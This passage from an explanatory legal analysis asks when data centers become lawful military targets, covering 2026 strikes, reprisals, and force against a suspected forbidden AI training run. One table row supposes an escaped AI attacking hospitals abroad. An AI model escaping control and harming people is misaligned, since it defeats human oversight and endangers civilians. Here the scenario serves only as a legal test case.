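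People who work at the site are civilians unless they take a direct part in hostilities. UNIDIR expects arguments over whether engineers who keep military systems running are taking a direct part. An engineer training a commercial model is not, so killing leading researchers, a rung on Delaney's ladder, would usually be harder to defend than attacking the chips.

#### What the defender owes its own civilians

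A government that owns or uses a data center must also take feasible steps to protect civilians under its control from attacks. Klonowska and Schmitt suggest that armed forces avoid commercial data centers, or keep their data in physically separate ones, or at least not share buildings with hospitals and banks. When North Korea attacked South Korea's dedicated military data center in 2017, civilian services were unaffected. Israel says it needs the big cloud companies because government data centers can't match their computing power.

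Klonowska and Schmitt argue in *Data Centers at War* (October 2026) that peacetime decisions about the location and protection of data centers may determine the risks civilians later face in a war. Hendrycks's advice to put AI data centers in remote places, with their own power supply, fits this duty well. His advice not to fortify them fits less well if the data centers also hold civilian systems.

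A state that moves its military computing abroad puts people in the host countries at risk. UNIDIR points out that an army may depend on data centers in neutral countries, and that an enemy could feel compelled to strike them there. A coalition trying to stop an AI developer with sites on three continents would face the same pressure.

### The claims governments made in 2026

Each government that struck data centers in 2026 offered a justification, and nearly all of them depend on facts that outsiders can't check.

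Iran attacked Amazon's sites in the Gulf, according to its state television, "to identify the role of these centres" in supporting enemy forces. Klonowska and Schmitt point out that an attacker has to establish that role before the attack. The problem may lie partly in the translation, since The Intercept paraphrased the aim as "highlight". Klonowska and Schmitt found no public evidence that any army was using the buildings. American rules generally require contractors to store military data inside the United States, although an army that wanted quick answers from an AI might prefer to run it nearby. If the sites had no military use and were not about to have one, the attacks were unlawful. In *Bombing Clouds*, Buzatu (2026) also accepts that commercial data centers can become military objectives when they support military AI, but this does not settle whether these ones had.

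Russia made more specific claims. *Russia Strikes Data Centers to Cripple Digital Backbone of Ukraine’s Military Command* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, repeats the defense ministry's statement that two Kyiv sites processed and transmitted information for the Ukrainian army. *Russia bombs Ukrainian data centers in latest escalation*, from Tom's Hardware, reports Russia's claim that Ukrainian military intelligence used another site, belonging to the company Datagroup. A strike on a Kyiv data center killed four people in the area. Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, replied that such sites are civilian and carry missile alerts.

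If Russia's claims are true, these sites were probably military objectives, even if they also carried air-raid alerts. The loss of the alerts would then count heavily in the assessment of civilian harm, since people may die without them. But Russia has published little evidence for its claims, and some of its defenders give reasons that the law does not accept. A retired colonel told Sputnik that the strikes aimed at infrastructure that supports the state and the economy as well as the military. In December, after a strike on a data center in Dnipro, a commentator told the Russian newspaper Argumenty i Fakty that such sites were lawful targets because most of their capacity served combat operations. He offered no evidence about the Dnipro site, and the way most of a sector's capacity is used does not show that a particular site is a lawful target.

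Ukraine's case has similar gaps. Fakti.bg's *Data Center Strikes*, relaying a Politico report, says the attacks on Yandex aimed to disrupt Russian military planning and communications. A senior official familiar with the operation also told Politico that the Ukrainians wanted to show Russia that "both sides can play in this game". Kubo Mačák, an expert on the law of war, said there might be grounds for treating a data center as a target if it was known to hold military intelligence or power military AI. A researcher at the Royal United Services Institute thought such attacks probably break the law.

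President Zelensky also said the strikes had made social media more bearable by silencing Russian bots. CNA's *Ukraine's drone strikes on Russian data centres* reports doubts about whether they did. Even if they did, hosting propaganda bots does not make a data center a military objective, according to legal experts cited in EuroZprávy.cz's *Je to ještě legitimní cíl?* Sberbank's unfinished site was not yet in use, so Ukraine would need evidence of how Russia's armed forces intended to use it.

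*Data Centers as Military Objectives* (Milanovic and Schmitt, 2026) examines four legal questions raised by Russian and Ukrainian attacks. ANNA News, a pro-Russian agency, reported on the article under a headline that Ukraine was violating international law, but wrote in the first sentence only that the strikes might violate it. The agency opened its report with Ukraine's failure to show military use and didn't mention there that the article also covers Russia's justifications.

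#### Retaliation is not a defense

Kyiv Independent's *Why Russia's war on Ukraine's data centers could backfire on Moscow* describes the Ukrainian strikes as retaliation for the Russian ones. That motive does not affect whether the strikes were lawful, regardless of whether Yandex's sites were military objectives or civilian. The law of war once widely permitted reprisals, which are otherwise illegal acts that a country commits to make its enemy stop breaking the law. But Additional Protocol I, which binds both Russia and Ukraine, as Lieber Institute's *Reprisals in International Humanitarian Law* notes, forbids reprisals against civilian objects.

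The rule is less secure elsewhere, and the United States disagrees with some of its closest allies about reprisals. Moir, in *Reappraising Reprisals against Enemy Civilians in Customary International Humanitarian Law*, points out that some countries never joined the Protocol and that others attached statements that may weaken the ban. A country outside the Protocol that lost a data center to an American strike might claim a right to destroy a civilian one in return.

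Officials can, in principle, face prosecution for attacks on civilian infrastructure. In 2024 the International Criminal Court issued arrest warrants for senior Russian commanders and a former defense minister over missile strikes on Ukraine's power grid, according to an Associated Press report in the Star Tribune. Nobody has brought a comparable case over an attack on a data center.

### One suspected site

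Suppose a private company owns a data center in a country that is at peace and has never joined the halt. Foreign intelligence agencies are 70% sure that the company is training a forbidden model there. The building also stores hospital records and processes card payments, and 200 people work in it.

The coalition has no right to use force on these facts. Nobody has attacked it, the country has consented to nothing, and a 70% chance of a forbidden training run is a much smaller chance of a catastrophe. The building is also a civilian object, and better intelligence would not change that. Even if the agencies were completely sure about the training run, they would have proved a breach of the coalition's rules and shown nothing about military use. Changing one fact at a time gives different results:

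| Change to the facts | May the coalition use force? | Is the building a lawful target? |
|---|---|---|
| The country signed a treaty that permits strikes | Perhaps, if its consent still stands | No |
| The Security Council has authorized force | Yes | No, without military use |
| The finished model will control the army's weapons | Only if an attack is imminent | Probably, if the evidence is good and the harm to civilians is not excessive |
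| An escaped AI in the building is attacking hospitals abroad, and the government refuses to disconnect it | Perhaps | Unclear, because the AI serves no army |

The second row looks odd, since the Council would have permitted force against a building that nobody may bomb. Some lawyers might argue that the Council can override the laws of war, but troops acting under its authority are normally expected to follow them. The Council could avoid the problem by sending people to shut the site down. After the Gulf War of 1991, the Council required Iraq to accept the destruction of its chemical weapons and long-range missiles under international supervision, and inspectors destroyed far more than the bombing had.

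Sabotaging the training run with code might also avoid the rules on targets. *Military objectives*, from the NATO-backed cyber defense center CCDCOE, says that these rules cover cyber operations, but that experts disagree about whether merely manipulating data is an "attack". If it is not, the ban on attacking civilian objects may not apply. The operation could still violate the country's sovereignty, but a court would have much less to object to than if the building had been set on fire with 200 people inside.

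### An exception for extinction

Someone who accepts Yudkowsky's premises may argue that the law should yield when the survival of humanity is at stake. The Charter was written with invasions in mind, and it assumes that a country can wait for an attack, survive it and seek help or compensation. None of that works if the first mistake kills everyone. They would say that a rule against bombing data centers has no value if obeying it leads to everyone's death.

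In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice could not decide whether using them would be unlawful in an extreme case of self-defense, when a state's survival was at stake. The judges split seven to seven, and the president's casting vote settled the wording. The opinion gives only limited support to the argument that if a threat to one state might excuse nuclear weapons, a threat to all states might excuse a conventional bomb. The court did not find that using nuclear weapons would be lawful, and it was discussing self-defense, which still requires an attack.

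The main objection is that every government could use the exception. In 2004, a panel of senior statesmen and officials advising the UN secretary-general concluded that a state that wants to attack to prevent a distant but terrible danger should take its evidence to the Security Council and not act alone, because "allowing one to so act is to allow all". The United States leads in AI, so it might be the first country attacked under the exception. The exception would also not stay confined to AI, because a government could describe a foreign virus laboratory, or an experiment to cool the climate, as a threat to humanity.

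Careful drafting could make the exception harder to abuse. Before striking, a state might have to publish its evidence, offer inspections, stop its own training runs and win the agreement of governments that are not its allies. These conditions would exclude most false claims. They would also make the exception resemble Security Council authorization without the veto, which the permanent members would be reluctant to accept. If enough governments agreed about the danger to write such a rule, they would probably also agree on a treaty that made the exception less necessary.

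A government that was sure an AI would cause human extinction could instead break the law openly and ask others to forgive it. NATO bombed Yugoslavia in 1999 without the UN Security Council's permission, to stop the persecution of Albanians in Kosovo, and an independent commission later called the campaign illegal but legitimate. An admitted breach seems better than a general exception because it leaves the rule in force for later cases. Other states can still cite the breach as a precedent, though. Several NATO governments had insisted Kosovo was a special case, but Vladimir Putin cited the bombing of Belgrade in his speech on the morning Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022.
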